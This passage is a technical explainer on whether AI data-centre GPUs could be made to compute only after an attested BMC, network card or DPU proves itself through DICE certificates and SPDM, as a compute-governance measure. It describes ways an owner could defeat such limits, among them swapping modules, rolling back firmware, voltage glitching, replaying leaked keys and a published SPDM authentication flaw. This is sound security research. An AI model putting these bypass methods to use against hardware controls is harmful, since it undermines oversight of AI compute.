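# Could a GPU Refuse to Run Unless an Attested BMC, NIC or DPU Answers?

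## The parts of an AI server and how a chip proves what it is

An AI server is a computer that does most of its work on graphics processing units (GPUs), the accelerator chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Data centres hold thousands of these servers, linked into clusters. Each server also contains several smaller processors that run their own software. A baseboard management controller (BMC) monitors and updates the server and controls its power, and network cards move data in and out.

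Some researchers who study how governments might verify or restrict the use of AI chips would put the monitoring or the limits in these smaller processors. That works only if the GPU cannot run without them. Could a GPU require cryptographic proof from such a part before it computes? To answer that, we first need to know how the server fits together and how a chip can prove what it is.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

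NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX B300 server has a typical layout. Two Intel Xeon chips, the host processors, run the operating system and the driver, the program that hands work to the GPUs. The eight B300 GPUs have 288 GB of memory each and exchange data with one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed link. Eight ConnectX-8 network interface cards (NICs) connect the server to the rest of the cluster at 800 gigabits per second each.

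Two more cards, both BlueField-3s, serve the storage and management networks. A BlueField-3 is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own general-purpose processors and operating system. In the older DGX B200, however, the BlueField-3 cards run in "NIC mode", as ordinary network cards, according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*.

The BMC sits on a small replaceable module and has its own network port. An operator can use the BMC to switch the server on, watch its screen or install new firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) without using the Xeons. If fewer than three of the DGX B300's twelve power supplies work, the server will not boot and only the BMC is available. The *Platform Management Communications Infrastructure (PMCI) Architecture White Paper* (2025) from DMTF, the industry association that writes the standards for this kind of management, gives independence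 from the operating system as a central aim.

NVIDIA makes the GPUs, network cards and DPUs, and it sells the DGX as a complete machine. But many other companies build their own servers around NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX board, which StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Wiwynn Contributions to the Open Compute Project Announced* describes as the de facto standard for AI training. Control of those servers is split between NVIDIA and the server maker. For example, Cisco's guide to one such machine lists Cisco's own BMC firmware alongside NVIDIA's driver and ConnectX-8 firmware.

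The chip that runs the BMC firmware often comes from yet another company. In 2024 ServeTheHome's *Gigabyte Shows Axiado BMC for NVIDIA MGX Systems* called ASPEED's AST2600 the most popular BMC chip. Supermicro uses it, while HPE and Dell have their own designs. The firmware may come from the server's maker, a specialist such as AMI, or the open-source project OpenBMC.

Network cards vary too. Lenovo Press lists the same eight B200 GPUs with either BlueField-3 or ConnectX-7 adapters. A GPU therefore leaves the factory without being matched to a particular BMC or network card, and any rule that ties it to one has to cover parts that the GPU's maker may neither build nor control.

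These parts exchange bulk data over PCIe, the standard high-speed bus inside computers. PCIe links host processors to GPUs and, in the DGX B300, also links the ConnectX-8 cards directly to the GPUs. Management messages use a format called MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol), which can run over PCIe, USB, I2C or I3C. I2C and I3C are slow, simple buses of a few wires that work even when the main data path is down.

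*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues), a specification by engineers at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, puts the BMC at the top of this message network, where it assigns an address to every other device. A multi-GPU board also has its own management controller, which *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu) calls the accelerator management controller. The server's BMC manages this controller through Redfish, a web-style interface. A query from a GPU to the BMC may therefore have to pass through the board's controller on the way.

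Management requests also go in an established direction. DMTF defines a managed device as one that responds to management requests and does not start management operations itself. Security checks follow the same pattern. In Blocker and colleagues' design, the BMC uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), DMTF's standard for such checks, to request proof of the GPU's identity and a report of its firmware. A GPU that checked the BMC would reverse these roles.

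### A limit that sits outside the GPU

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers where existing servers could hold a processor that checks how an AI developer uses its chips. The options include the network card, the BMC and the replaceable BMC module. Traffic between servers passes through the network card. The BMC module already reads data such as power use, and an operator can swap it without touching the GPUs. But Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator. For example, if a BMC module contains a rule that caps the server's power during large training runs, the owner could replace it with a module that lacks the rule, and the GPUs would compute as before. For the rule to hold, the GPU itself must compute only while an approved BMC, NIC or DPU (the *management peer*)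 proves its identity and state. We call this requirement the *peer check*.

### Signatures, hashes and fuses

A peer check would rely on several standard tools, including hash functions, which turn any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string as the original. A *measurement* is a hash of a device's firmware or configuration, reported as evidence.

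A key pair consists of a private key, which stays inside a device, and a public key, which anyone may have. The device signs data with the private key, and others use the public key to check the signatures. *Authentication* means proof that the other side holds a particular private key. In *attestation*, the device also signs its measurements as evidence of which firmware and configuration it is running.

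A public key is a number that doesn't show what it belongs to. A certificate is a signed statement that supplies this information, such as "this key belongs to a network card that we made". The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain. The checker follows the chain until it reaches a *trust anchor*, a public key or root certificate that it already holds. In a peer check, the GPU would need to hold a trust anchor for every maker whose parts count as approved.

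Anyone can record a signature and replay it later. To detect replays, the checking side usually sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that the other side must include in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurements may still be weeks old if the device took them at start-up.

Fuses are bits on a chip that can be set once and never reset. Makers use them to store keys, settings and minimum firmware versions. In *secure boot*, unchangeable code in the chip checks the maker's signature on the firmware before running it, and fuses often fix which public key the code accepts. *Rollback protection* stops the device from loading firmware older than a recorded security version, so an owner cannot reinstall a genuine but flawed release. Neither protection is absolute. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which a brief voltage disturbance, timed to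 the signature check, lets unsigned firmware run on chips without defences against it.

Secure boot alone would not be enough for a peer check, because its result stays inside the device. A GPU could not tell a BMC with secure boot from one without it. The *DICE Security Guide*, an unofficial tutorial for OpenBMC developers, explains that secure boot stops unauthorised firmware from running, while attestation shows an outsider which firmware did run. Both depend on a *root of trust*, the hardware and unchangeable code that all later checks rely on.

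### Attester, verifier and endorser

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties in attestation. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* evaluates that evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result, for example by granting or denying access. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the integrity of the attester's measurement and signing, and a *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that count as good.

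In a peer check, the BMC, NIC or DPU is the attester and its maker is the endorser. The GPU is the relying party because it runs or refuses to run depending on the result. The choice of verifier is less obvious. The architecture allows one machine to be both the relying party and the verifier, but the GPU would then have to check the evidence itself, using an up-to-date list of good measurements for every approved peer.

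Alternatively, the peer could send its evidence to an outside verifier, receive a signed verdict, and show the verdict to the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model. It spares the GPU most of the work, because the GPU only has to check the verifier's signature and apply its own policy. But it adds a serious risk, because a GPU that needs fresh verdicts to run will stop computing if the verifier is unreachable.

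OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, a specification for open-source firmware that runs on a server's root of trust, already includes a local verifier that can check network cards and accelerators with no outside connection. Here again, the accelerator is the part being checked. The closest precedent for the reverse, where the accelerator depends on a check of another part, is a watchdog timer that Birkholz and colleagues describe. The timer sits in a protected part of a machine and forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh results showing that the system is healthy. This defeats malware that blocks restarts to hold a fleet of devices hostage. A peer check would also act when no answer arrives, but it would idle the GPUs instead of rebooting the machine.

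An endorsement also does not establish that a device is permitted. A company may accept that a laptop is a genuine product of a reputable maker and still keep it off the network because the company does not own it. A GPU that accepted every genuine BMC from a given maker would be like a company that let every such laptop onto its network.

### How DICE gives firmware its own key

The attester needs a private key that other firmware cannot steal or reproduce. If the key were simply stored in flash memory, any running firmware, including malicious firmware, could read it and sign false measurements. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) instead computes the key at every start from a secret built into the chip and the hash of the firmware about to run.

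Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the procedure. The built-in value is the *unique device secret*, or UDS, which chip makers typically keep in fuses. After a reset, the following happens before any ordinary firmware runs:

1. The DICE code, which alone can read the UDS, computes the hash of the first layer of firmware.
2. It combines the UDS and the hash through a one-way function. The result is the *compound device identifier*, or CDI.
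3. It blocks access to the UDS and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and passes the CDI to it.

The central step is one line:

CDI = KDF(UDS, H(firmware))

H is a hash function, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some further input into a new secret. The Trusted Computing Group lets the manufacturer choose the KDF. One option is to hash the two values joined end to end, H(UDS ‖ H(firmware)). The other is HMAC(UDS, H(firmware)), a keyed hash that protects the UDS better. With either option, someone who has the CDI and the firmware cannot work out the UDS.

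Despite being called an identifier, the CDI is a secret. A verifier can use it only through keys and certificates, and Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies how to make them, which the general specification leaves open. Before locking the UDS, the DICE code derives a key pair, the device key, directly from the UDS. It then derives a second pair, the attestation key, from the CDI and signs a certificate for it with the device key. Finally, it destroys the private half of the device key, which therefore exists only briefly at each start. The maker has already certified the public half in the factory, so the certificate chain runs from the maker to the device key to the attestation key.

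Each layer of firmware can repeat this step for the next. The first layer hashes the second, uses its own CDI in place of the UDS in the formula, and produces a CDI and a certificate for the second layer. It must erase or lock its own CDI before the second layer starts. A change in any layer therefore changes the keys of that layer and every later one, but not the keys of earlier layers.

### One network card, two firmware versions

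For example, a network card with the device secret U leaves the factory with firmware version 1, whose hash is h₁, and its owner later installs version 2, whose hash is h₂. This simplified example assumes that the card has a single layer of firmware, its settings stay the same, and the same company signs both versions.

| Item | Where it comes from | Under version 1 | Under version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
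| Device secret | Factory | U | U |
| Device key pair | U | D | D |
| Maker's certificate for D | Factory | Same | Same |
| CDI for attestation | U and the firmware hash | C₁ = KDF(U, h₁) | C₂ = KDF(U, h₂) |
| Attestation key pair | The CDI | A₁ | A₂ |
| Certificate for the attestation key | Signed with D | Names A₁ and h₁ | Names A₂ and h₂ |
| CDI for sealing | U and the firmware's signing authority | S | S |

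The device key D stays the same after a firmware update, while the attestation key changes. The new attestation key is derived using the new firmware's hash, so no one has to issue it by hand. The last row shows an optional part of Google's profile, a "sealing" secret used to encrypt stored data. This secret is designed not to depend on the code's hash, so that the card can still read its own data after an update. It would change if a different authority approved the firmware.

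Suppose an attacker installs altered firmware with hash hₓ, and secure boot fails to stop it. The card starts and derives KDF(U, hₓ), which matches neither C₁ nor C₂. The altered firmware cannot compute the genuine values because that requires U, which the DICE code locked before the firmware started. It can sign any message, but only with a key whose certificate contains hₓ.

If the GPU checking the card stored A₁ as the approved key, it would reject the card after the first routine update. If it instead stores the maker's root certificate and a list of approved hashes, it can follow the chain to D, then to A₂, and look up h₂. Someone must add h₂ to the list before the card restarts with version 2. The *DICE Security Guide* gives BMC operators the same warning about their lists of expected firmware. If they forget, a check fails, but under a peer check the same mistake would leave the server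 unable to do any work.

The derivation is deterministic, so returning to version 1 reproduces exactly C₁ and A₁. If a bug in version 1 let an attacker copy C₁, the attacker can keep signing with A₁ and presenting A₁'s genuine certificate even after the update to version 2, until verifiers remove h₁ from their lists. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a leaked CDI like this can allow impersonation. Rollback protection on the card does not stop the impersonation, because the attacker no longer needs the card.

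Some designs derive the device key from the first CDI instead of the UDS. Under Trusted Computing Group's definition, any change to the measured code changes the CDI, so this key changes whenever the first layer of firmware does. The *DICE Security Guide* calls such a key stable across updates of that layer, which cannot be right under that definition. Makers who want a lasting identity can put the first layer in read-only memory, where it never changes.

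### What a DICE certificate proves

If the chain is valid, the hash is on the list and the signature covers a fresh nonce, the verifier can conclude that the signer has a key that a maker-endorsed chip derived when it started a particular piece of firmware. This is strong evidence of identity, and it rules out the easiest fraud, a homemade board presented as an approved BMC.

DICE still depends on the maker. OpenPRoT explicitly assumes that the boot code has no vulnerabilities, that nobody can extract secrets from the fuses, and that the hardware prevents other code from accessing them. Key handling in the factory matters as much, because an attacker who compromises it can forge evidence from then on. The Trusted Computing Group also permits makers of complex devices, such as BMC vendors, to update the DICE code itself through a secure process. These updates do not change the CDI, so a verifier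 does not see them.

The certificate also does not prove that the firmware behaves well, because a hash only identifies the code. If version 2 contains a flaw, every card that runs it will still attest successfully. DICE also takes the hash before the firmware starts, so an attacker who breaks into a running BMC through its network port does not change the measurement. This second case is more worrying for a governance scheme, because the server's owner has plenty of time and full access to the BMC.

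The inputs to the derivation are a secret, some code and some settings, none of which records which chassis or country the device is in. A genuine BMC in another building, connected over a network, would show the same certificate and validly sign the GPU's nonce.

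## How SPDM lets a device demand proof from the other side

To check a peer, the GPU must be able to request the other chip's certificate and tell a live answer from a replayed one. SPDM lets it do both. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) covers version 1.4 of the protocol, which does not depend on any particular type of physical connection.

The device that opens an SPDM connection is the *requester* and the device that answers is the *responder*, and they keep these roles until the connection ends. Normally the BMC is the requester and the GPU is the responder, so the GPU proves itself to the BMC. For a peer check, the GPU needs proof from the BMC. SPDM allows this, but the proof the BMC provides is weaker than the GPU's.

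### The BMC checks the GPU

A full exchange has nine pairs of messages:

| The BMC sends | The GPU returns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | VERSION | The GPU lists the SPDM versions it supports, and the BMC picks one |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | CAPABILITIES | Each side declares its optional features |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | ALGORITHMS | The BMC offers cryptographic algorithms, and the GPU selects one of each type |
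| GET_DIGESTS | DIGESTS | The GPU sends hashes of its certificate chains, so the BMC can skip a chain it already has |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE | The GPU sends a certificate chain |
| CHALLENGE | CHALLENGE_AUTH | The GPU signs a nonce to prove its identity |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | MEASUREMENTS | The GPU reports its firmware and configuration |
| KEY_EXCHANGE | KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP | The two sides agree on secret keys, and the GPU signs its reply |
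| FINISH | FINISH_RSP | Both sides confirm the keys, and an encrypted or authenticated session begins |

Only the first three pairs are required, so a part that supports SPDM may be unable to sign anything. A peer check therefore depends on which optional messages the part supports.

The GPU can rule out old SPDM versions by leaving them off its list, so the BMC has to use a newer one or give up. The choice of algorithm affects message size. Version 1.4 includes signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and one of them, ML-DSA-87, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes. A signature on the widely used P-384 elliptic curve takes 96 bytes, and the difference is noticeable on a slow management bus.

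Both sides keep a *transcript*, a record of the messages they exchange. In reply to CHALLENGE, the GPU computes

signature = Sign(GPU's private key, transcript)

where the transcript includes a 32-byte nonce from the BMC. The GPU adds a nonce of its own, so that the BMC cannot make it sign data of the BMC's choosing. The transcript also covers the opening messages. If an attacker alters one of them, for example to force a weaker algorithm, the two sides end up with different transcripts and the signature fails.

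The GPU reports its measurements in numbered blocks, each covering some part of its firmware or settings. The BMC can send a new nonce and ask for signed measurements. A capability flag shows whether the GPU can measure itself again on request or may repeat the values from its last reset.

The key exchange usually uses Diffie-Hellman. The BMC picks a temporary secret number a and sends gᵃ, where g is a public value. The GPU picks its own secret b and sends gᵇ. Both can compute gᵃᵇ and derive the session keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly do so. The GPU signs its reply, which ties the new keys to its identity. DMTF treats this signature as equivalent to an answer to CHALLENGE, so a BMC that opens a session can skip sending CHALLENGE.

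In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) ran SPDM on a simple virtual device and found that start-up took tens of milliseconds. A small management chip might be slower, but speed is unlikely to make a peer check impractical.

At the end of this exchange, the BMC has proof of the GPU's identity and a report of its firmware, but the GPU has no proof about the BMC. Any device that could reach the GPU over the same bus could have opened the session.

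### The GPU checks the BMC

Mutual authentication closes part of this gap. Both sides must declare support for it with the MUT_AUTH_CAP flag. The BMC must also set the flag that shows it can supply certificates, unless the GPU already stores the BMC's public key. If the GPU has to fetch the certificates during the exchange, both sides must also set the ENCAP_CAP flag for *encapsulated requests*.

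Encapsulated requests get around a limitation of SPDM, which is that the responder normally cannot ask questions. The GPU puts its question inside a reply, and the BMC puts its answer inside the next request. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The BMC sends KEY_EXCHANGE, as before.
2. In its reply, the GPU sets a field called MutAuthRequested, which tells the BMC that it must prove its identity.
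3. The BMC sends GET_ENCAPSULATED_REQUEST. The GPU's reply contains a GET_DIGESTS request.
4. The BMC delivers hashes of its certificate chains. The GPU's acknowledgement contains a GET_CERTIFICATE request, and the BMC delivers the chain.
5. The GPU's last acknowledgement names the chain that the BMC must use.
6. The BMC sends FINISH with a signature from the matching private key.
7. The GPU checks the chain against its trust anchor and checks the signature. If both are valid, it sends FINISH_RSP.

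Leaving out two optional items, the BMC's signature is

signature = Sign(BMC's private key, opening messages ‖ H(GPU's chain) ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP ‖ H(BMC's chain) ‖ header of FINISH)

with H and ‖ as in the DICE formulas. KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP contains 32 random bytes from the GPU, and these serve as the nonce. The signature also covers both certificate chains and both halves of the key exchange, so an attacker cannot move it into a session with someone else.

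If the GPU already holds the BMC's certificates, a shorter version skips steps 3 to 5 and goes straight from the GPU's reply to FINISH. Version 1.4 still includes an older method, in which the GPU sends the BMC an encapsulated CHALLENGE, but DMTF has deprecated it and tells implementers to authenticate the requester during the key exchange instead.

A device can hold up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. Slot 0 is the default, and a server maker or an IT administrator can fill the others. The extra slots could help with a problem from the previous section, that a genuine BMC is not necessarily a permitted one. A regulator, or a company acting for it, could issue a second certificate to each BMC that has the approved monitoring. The GPU would request that chain in step 5 and check it against the regulator's root. If an owner put a home-made certificate in the slot, the check would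 fail because the certificate would not lead back to that root.

However, mutual authentication does not by itself make the GPU refuse to work. The GPU requests it by setting MutAuthRequested in a reply, and it sends no reply if nobody opens a session. A server owner could therefore avoid the request by disconnecting the BMC from the GPU. SPDM also allows sessions in which only the responder proves its identity, so a BMC could declare that it does not support mutual authentication and still open a session. SPDM can carry the BMC's proof, but to enforce the check, the GPU's maker would have to write firmware that starts in a locked state and unlocks only after a session in which the BMC has signed.

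### Identity without a firmware report

Suppose a BMC's maker has released two versions of its firmware, and only version 2 contains a monitoring function that a regulator requires. The owner reinstalls version 1, which has a valid signature from the maker and starts normally. Will the GPU detect the change?

If the BMC signs with a long-term device key, its signature does not show which firmware it is running. DMTF describes a hardware identity key as constant whatever firmware the device runs, so a BMC running a different version would present the same certificate and produce an equally valid signature. The GPU has therefore authenticated the BMC without receiving any attestation from it.

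While a session is being set up, SPDM 1.4 lets the GPU encapsulate only GET_DIGESTS and GET_CERTIFICATE requests, so it cannot use GET_MEASUREMENTS to request the BMC's measurements. If it sends any other request, the BMC must end the session. The key exchange has a field for a summary of measurements, but it carries only the responder's measurements to the requester, which here means the GPU's measurements to the BMC.

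Encapsulated requests remain available after the set-up phase for other purposes, such as changing the session keys. But a BMC acting as requester has no standard way to declare that it can report measurements. Three bits in the responder's list of capabilities show whether it can report measurements, sign them and take fresh ones. The same bits in the requester's list are reserved and have no assigned meaning. A GPU maker therefore could not count on BMCs from several suppliers to answer a request for measurements.

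SPDM has a format for vendor-defined requests, so a GPU maker and a BMC maker could still agree on a private message for this purpose between their products. But BMC makers in general would have no common message to implement, and each private message would need its own security review.

### Putting the firmware hash in the certificate

A better solution is to use the certificate, the one thing the GPU can always request. As the previous section explained, a device with DICE derives its attestation key from the hash of its firmware and includes that hash in a certificate. SPDM supports this kind of certificate and calls it an *alias certificate*. The long-term device key signs the alias certificate, and the key in the alias certificate signs the SPDM messages.

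Alias certificates require no new messages. The BMC running version 1 would have to present a certificate that identifies that version by its hash. The GPU would not find the hash on the approved list, so it would stay locked.

The firmware hash in a DICE certificate may be better evidence than an ordinary measurement report. Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023), a white paper on how protected software and devices can check each other, tells verifiers to prefer the certificate's hash when both are available. If the firmware that answers SPDM requests has been altered, it could report a false measurement of itself. A DICE certificate avoids this problem because an earlier layer measured the firmware before it ran.

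But DMTF does not require any of this. It says that a device "might" use a firmware measurement when deriving the alias keys, and that alias certificates can contain firmware information in a format DMTF leaves to other standards bodies. The requester also has no flag to show which kind of certificate it uses. The GPU would have to read the certificate, recognise the format and reject a BMC whose certificate contains no firmware hash.

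A firmware update changes the alias key, so the short version of mutual authentication would fail after every BMC update. The GPU would then need to use the longer version and fetch the new certificate chain.

The certificate also covers only the firmware the device booted. Intel notes that some devices can update their code without a reset and may then keep reporting the identity and measurements from their last start. A BMC that worked this way could still attest to version 2 after an update had removed the monitoring function. A peer check would have to forbid such updates or require a new identity after each one.

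### Letting the GPU open the connection

The GPU could also act as the requester. DMTF allows two devices to be requester and responder to each other, and treats each direction as a separate connection. In the second connection, the GPU would send GET_MEASUREMENTS, and the BMC would answer with a signed report that covers the GPU's nonce.

SPDM gives the GPU more than a DICE certificate does. The GPU can ask the BMC for individual measurements, including settings, and repeat the request during a long training run. It can also receive the BMC's DICE certificate in the same exchange.

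Making the GPU the requester also helps with BMC updates. The requester chooses what happens to a session if the responder changes its firmware or configuration while running. By default, the responder must end the session once the change takes effect, so a BMC update forces a new check when the GPU is the requester. If the BMC is the requester instead, SPDM's session policy covers only changes to the GPU.

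The GPU needs additional code to open connections and evaluate measurements, and the BMC needs additional code to answer. The link between them must also let the GPU send requests and keep the two connections separate. This would be unusual in a server where the BMC normally starts management requests. Some BMCs might also provide only measurements from their last reset. A GPU that required fresh ones would need the BMC to be restarted, and SPDM has no command for that.

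Of these two approaches, DICE certificates need fewer changes and are probably enough to enforce a list of approved firmware. Exchanging roles is worth the extra work if the check must also cover settings or changes during operation.

### An accelerator that accepts work only from approved hosts

An Intel white paper describes the published design closest to a peer check. The paper is mainly about trusted execution environments (TEEs), which here are protected virtual machines that the computer's operator cannot read. Software in a TEE usually checks a device before sending it confidential data. Intel also considers the reverse case, in which a cloud company builds a special accelerator that accepts work only from certain protected virtual machines or host platforms.

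The accelerator uses SPDM's mutual authentication, but it receives an unusual certificate. Intel calls the method *Attested SPDM*:

1. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and hashes the public key.
2. It passes this hash to the processor, which returns a report containing the hash, a measurement of the TEE and information about the host platform.
3. A separate quoting TEE turns the report into a *quote*, which devices outside the processor can verify.
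4. The TEE puts the quote in a certificate for the temporary key, signs the certificate with that same key and sends it to the accelerator.
5. The accelerator checks the certificate, the quote and the measurement against its own policy. It continues with the session only if all of them pass.

The hash in step 2 makes this secure. The certificate is self-signed, so an attacker could make one and copy a genuine quote into it. But the quote contains the hash of a particular public key, so the attacker couldn't use the quote without the matching private key, which never leaves the TEE.

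The same idea could work for a BMC. Its root of trust would sign a statement containing the current measurements and the hash of a temporary key, and the BMC would present this statement inside a certificate. This is more flexible than an ordinary DICE certificate because, as Intel notes, the certificate can carry any data that the device's policy requires, such as a log of events since start-up. But the GPU has to understand a special format, and it cannot rely on the usual check that the certificate chain leads to a known root.

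The statement also has to be recent. In Intel's outline, the report's input is the hash of the key, not a nonce from the accelerator. The BMC's signature in FINISH would prove that the BMC holds the key now, but if it reused the key for weeks, the measurements could be weeks old. A GPU could solve this by requiring the statement to include a nonce that the GPU supplied.

The same issues arise in TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client software, sets four goals. The evidence must be fresh, unaltered and authentic, and the host's identity must be bound to the code it runs. The last goal is meant to stop relay attacks, in which one machine passes off another's evidence as its own. These goals would be a sensible minimum for any new way of attesting a BMC to a GPU.

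Intel also describes a two-phase alternative for when the full TEE is not ready at the start of the session. First, the host opens an ordinary session in which only the device proves its identity. Later, the TEE sends its evidence through that session, and the device decides whether to accept it. Both phases must use the same session, or one party could open the session and another could supply the evidence. This approach would suit a BMC that finishes starting up after the GPU does, and it would not change the SPDM handshake. But the GPU and BMC makers would have to define the later messages themselves.

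The white paper is a limited precedent. It shows that engineers at a large chip company considered it reasonable for an accelerator to refuse work from an unapproved host. However, the check it describes examines software on the host processor and serves the accelerator's owner, who may be the adversary in a peer check. The paper also describes only a design, and Intel does not guarantee that the interfaces in it will ever become available.

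### Shared secrets instead of certificates

SPDM also works without certificates if both devices already hold the same secret, called a *pre-shared key*. Each device proves that it knows the secret by computing a keyed hash of the messages. This requires much less computation than public-key signatures, so it suits very simple chips. DMTF recommends a secret of at least 256 bits.

A chip does not need to store a separate secret for every partner, because it can derive each one from its built-in device secret and a public value that the partner sends as a hint. If two devices each act as both requester and responder to the other, they must use a different secret for each direction.

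Authentication with pre-shared keys is mutual by design, as long as both sides contribute something new to each session. However, DMTF lets a simple responder omit its nonce, so an attacker could record a genuine exchange and replay it later to open a session. DMTF points out that the false session would not leak any secrets, because the attacker still does not have the session keys. Replay is a bigger problem for a peer check, because the GPU might unlock as soon as a session exists. A GPU that used pre-shared keys would have to supply its own nonce and stay locked until the BMC had answered it.

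Like a long-term device certificate, a pre-shared key proves nothing about the device's firmware. The server's maker would also have to install the keys during assembly and again whenever a technician replaced either part.

### Keeping the session alive

A check at start-up would not stop an owner from removing the BMC an hour later. For long sessions, SPDM has a *heartbeat*, in which the requester sends a short message and the responder acknowledges it. Both sides must support the feature. The responder sets the interval, in whole seconds up to 255, when it replies to the key exchange. A value of zero turns the heartbeat off.

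In the usual arrangement, the GPU would set the heartbeat interval and the BMC would have to keep sending heartbeats. A missed heartbeat would reveal a disconnected or crashed BMC within minutes, and the GPU's firmware could then stop accepting work. But a heartbeat proves only that the sender still has the session keys, so the heartbeats would continue if an attacker took over the running BMC. The GPU would need to repeat the attestation periodically to detect a change in firmware.

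Sessions also end for innocent reasons. If the BMC restarts or its SPDM software fails, it can begin again with GET_VERSION, which cancels every session between the two devices. GET_VERSION is sent outside the session, without encryption or a signature, so anyone who can send messages that appear to come from the BMC could interrupt the connection at will. A GPU that locked immediately would lose computing time with each interruption. If it allowed a grace period, an owner could run the GPU without the BMC for that long, and perhaps repeatedly if a new session restarted the grace period.

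SPDM has an END_SESSION message for deliberately closing a session, and a device can send it only inside that session. The message closes the channel but does not affect the GPU's ability to compute. As with authentication, the GPU's maker would have to decide what the GPU does when a session ends.

### What formal analysis has found

A peer check relies on the security of SPDM itself. In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023) built the first formal models of the three ways to set up a session in SPDM 1.2.1, which use certificates, pre-shared secret keys, or public keys that a maker has stored in the other device. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol and can prove that none exist within that model. They proved the main security properties for each of the three, but had to analyse each one separately because the complete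 protocol was too complex.

Cremers, Dax and Naska then combined all the protocol's modes in one model in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024). The new model has 71 rules, while the earlier ones had between 22 and 41 each. It assumes an attacker who can read, change, drop or invent any message on the network and can obtain false certificates for honest devices. Any number of devices can run any number of sessions at once.

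Using Tamarin, the researchers found a critical flaw in the protocol, though they had expected to confirm that it was secure. An attacker with no keys could start a session in certificate mode, where the requester may remain anonymous, and finish it as if it were a pre-shared key session. Because the responder did not track which mode it was in, it accepted the ending and treated the attacker as having proved knowledge of the pre-shared key.

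The earlier models could not have revealed this, because each contained only one mode. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack against libspdm, the official reference implementation, and confirmed that versions going back to 2021 were vulnerable. The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

This flaw would defeat a peer check. The attacker is a requester that pretends to be an approved partner, and the victim is the responder, which is the GPU's usual role. A GPU with vulnerable software would have accepted a false BMC that held no secret. The attack requires a responder that supports both certificates and pre-shared keys, so a GPU that offered only certificates would have avoided the problem. Only two of the implementations that the researchers could examine supported pre-shared keys, and both were vulnerable.

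The fix is for the responder to record how the session began and reject a final message that belongs to another mode. The standard's developers adopted this rule in the specification and released a patch for libspdm about two months after the report. Cremers and colleagues added the rule to their model and proved that, in the corrected protocol, the responder's identity is authentic, measurements arrive unaltered, mutual authentication holds in every mode, and the attacker does not learn the secret from which the two sides derive their session keys.

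The third property matters most for a peer check. It means that if the GPU completes a session with a BMC, a BMC with the right key took part in the same session, in the same mode and with the same messages. The proof covers version 1.2 with the fix, but does not automatically extend to versions 1.3 and 1.4, which added features. The flaw is a good reason not to assume that a new combination of secure parts is secure.

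Some weaknesses remained after the fix. Cremers and colleagues warn that a badly designed vendor-defined request can break most of the protocol's guarantees, which is a reason not to use vendor-defined messages to report a BMC's firmware. They also found that devices may keep certificates from earlier connections and check their validity only when first storing them. A GPU that did this could keep accepting a BMC whose certificate had expired. Since certificates need not contain a device identifier, one device might also be able to pass for another whose certificate the GPU had stored.

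The model's attacker resembles a server's owner in some respects, since both can intercept any message between the BMC and the GPU. But the model assumes perfect cryptography and honest devices that keep their private keys secret, whereas an owner with physical access to the BMC can try to extract its key.

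## What data-centre GPUs attest today, and to whom

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already use SPDM, fused keys and signed measurements, which a peer check would also need. In an optional mode called *confidential computing*, the GPUs use these tools to attest themselves to another party. A GPU in this mode also holds back work until certain steps are complete, so this mode is the best place to look for an existing dependence on another component.

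### Protecting a tenant from the server's owner

Suppose a hospital rents a GPU from a cloud company and wants to run patient records through an AI model without letting the company see them. The hospital's software runs in a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), the kind of TEE described in Intel's white paper. The host processor encrypts the CVM's memory, and both Intel and AMD sell processors that can do this. But the records travel to the GPU over PCIe, where the cloud company could intercept them. In confidential computing mode, the CVM and the GPU encrypt this traffic, and the GPU blocks outside access to a protected part of its memory.

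Before sending any records, the hospital needs proof that it has reached a genuine GPU with sound firmware. There is much less reason for the GPU to verify the hospital, because the hospital owns the data.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and the Ohio State University, describes the attacker that NVIDIA's design assumes. This attacker controls the server's operating system and can watch or alter the traffic between the host processor and the GPU. It can also change the GPU's settings through the BMC, install different GPU firmware, or remove the GPU.

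A peer check starts from almost the opposite assumptions to confidential computing. It would make the GPU rely on the BMC, which confidential computing treats as one of the attacker's tools. It would also deliberately stop the GPU when the peer doesn't answer. Confidential computing doesn't protect against someone stopping the GPU, because whoever runs the server can do that anyway.

### Studying a closed product from outside

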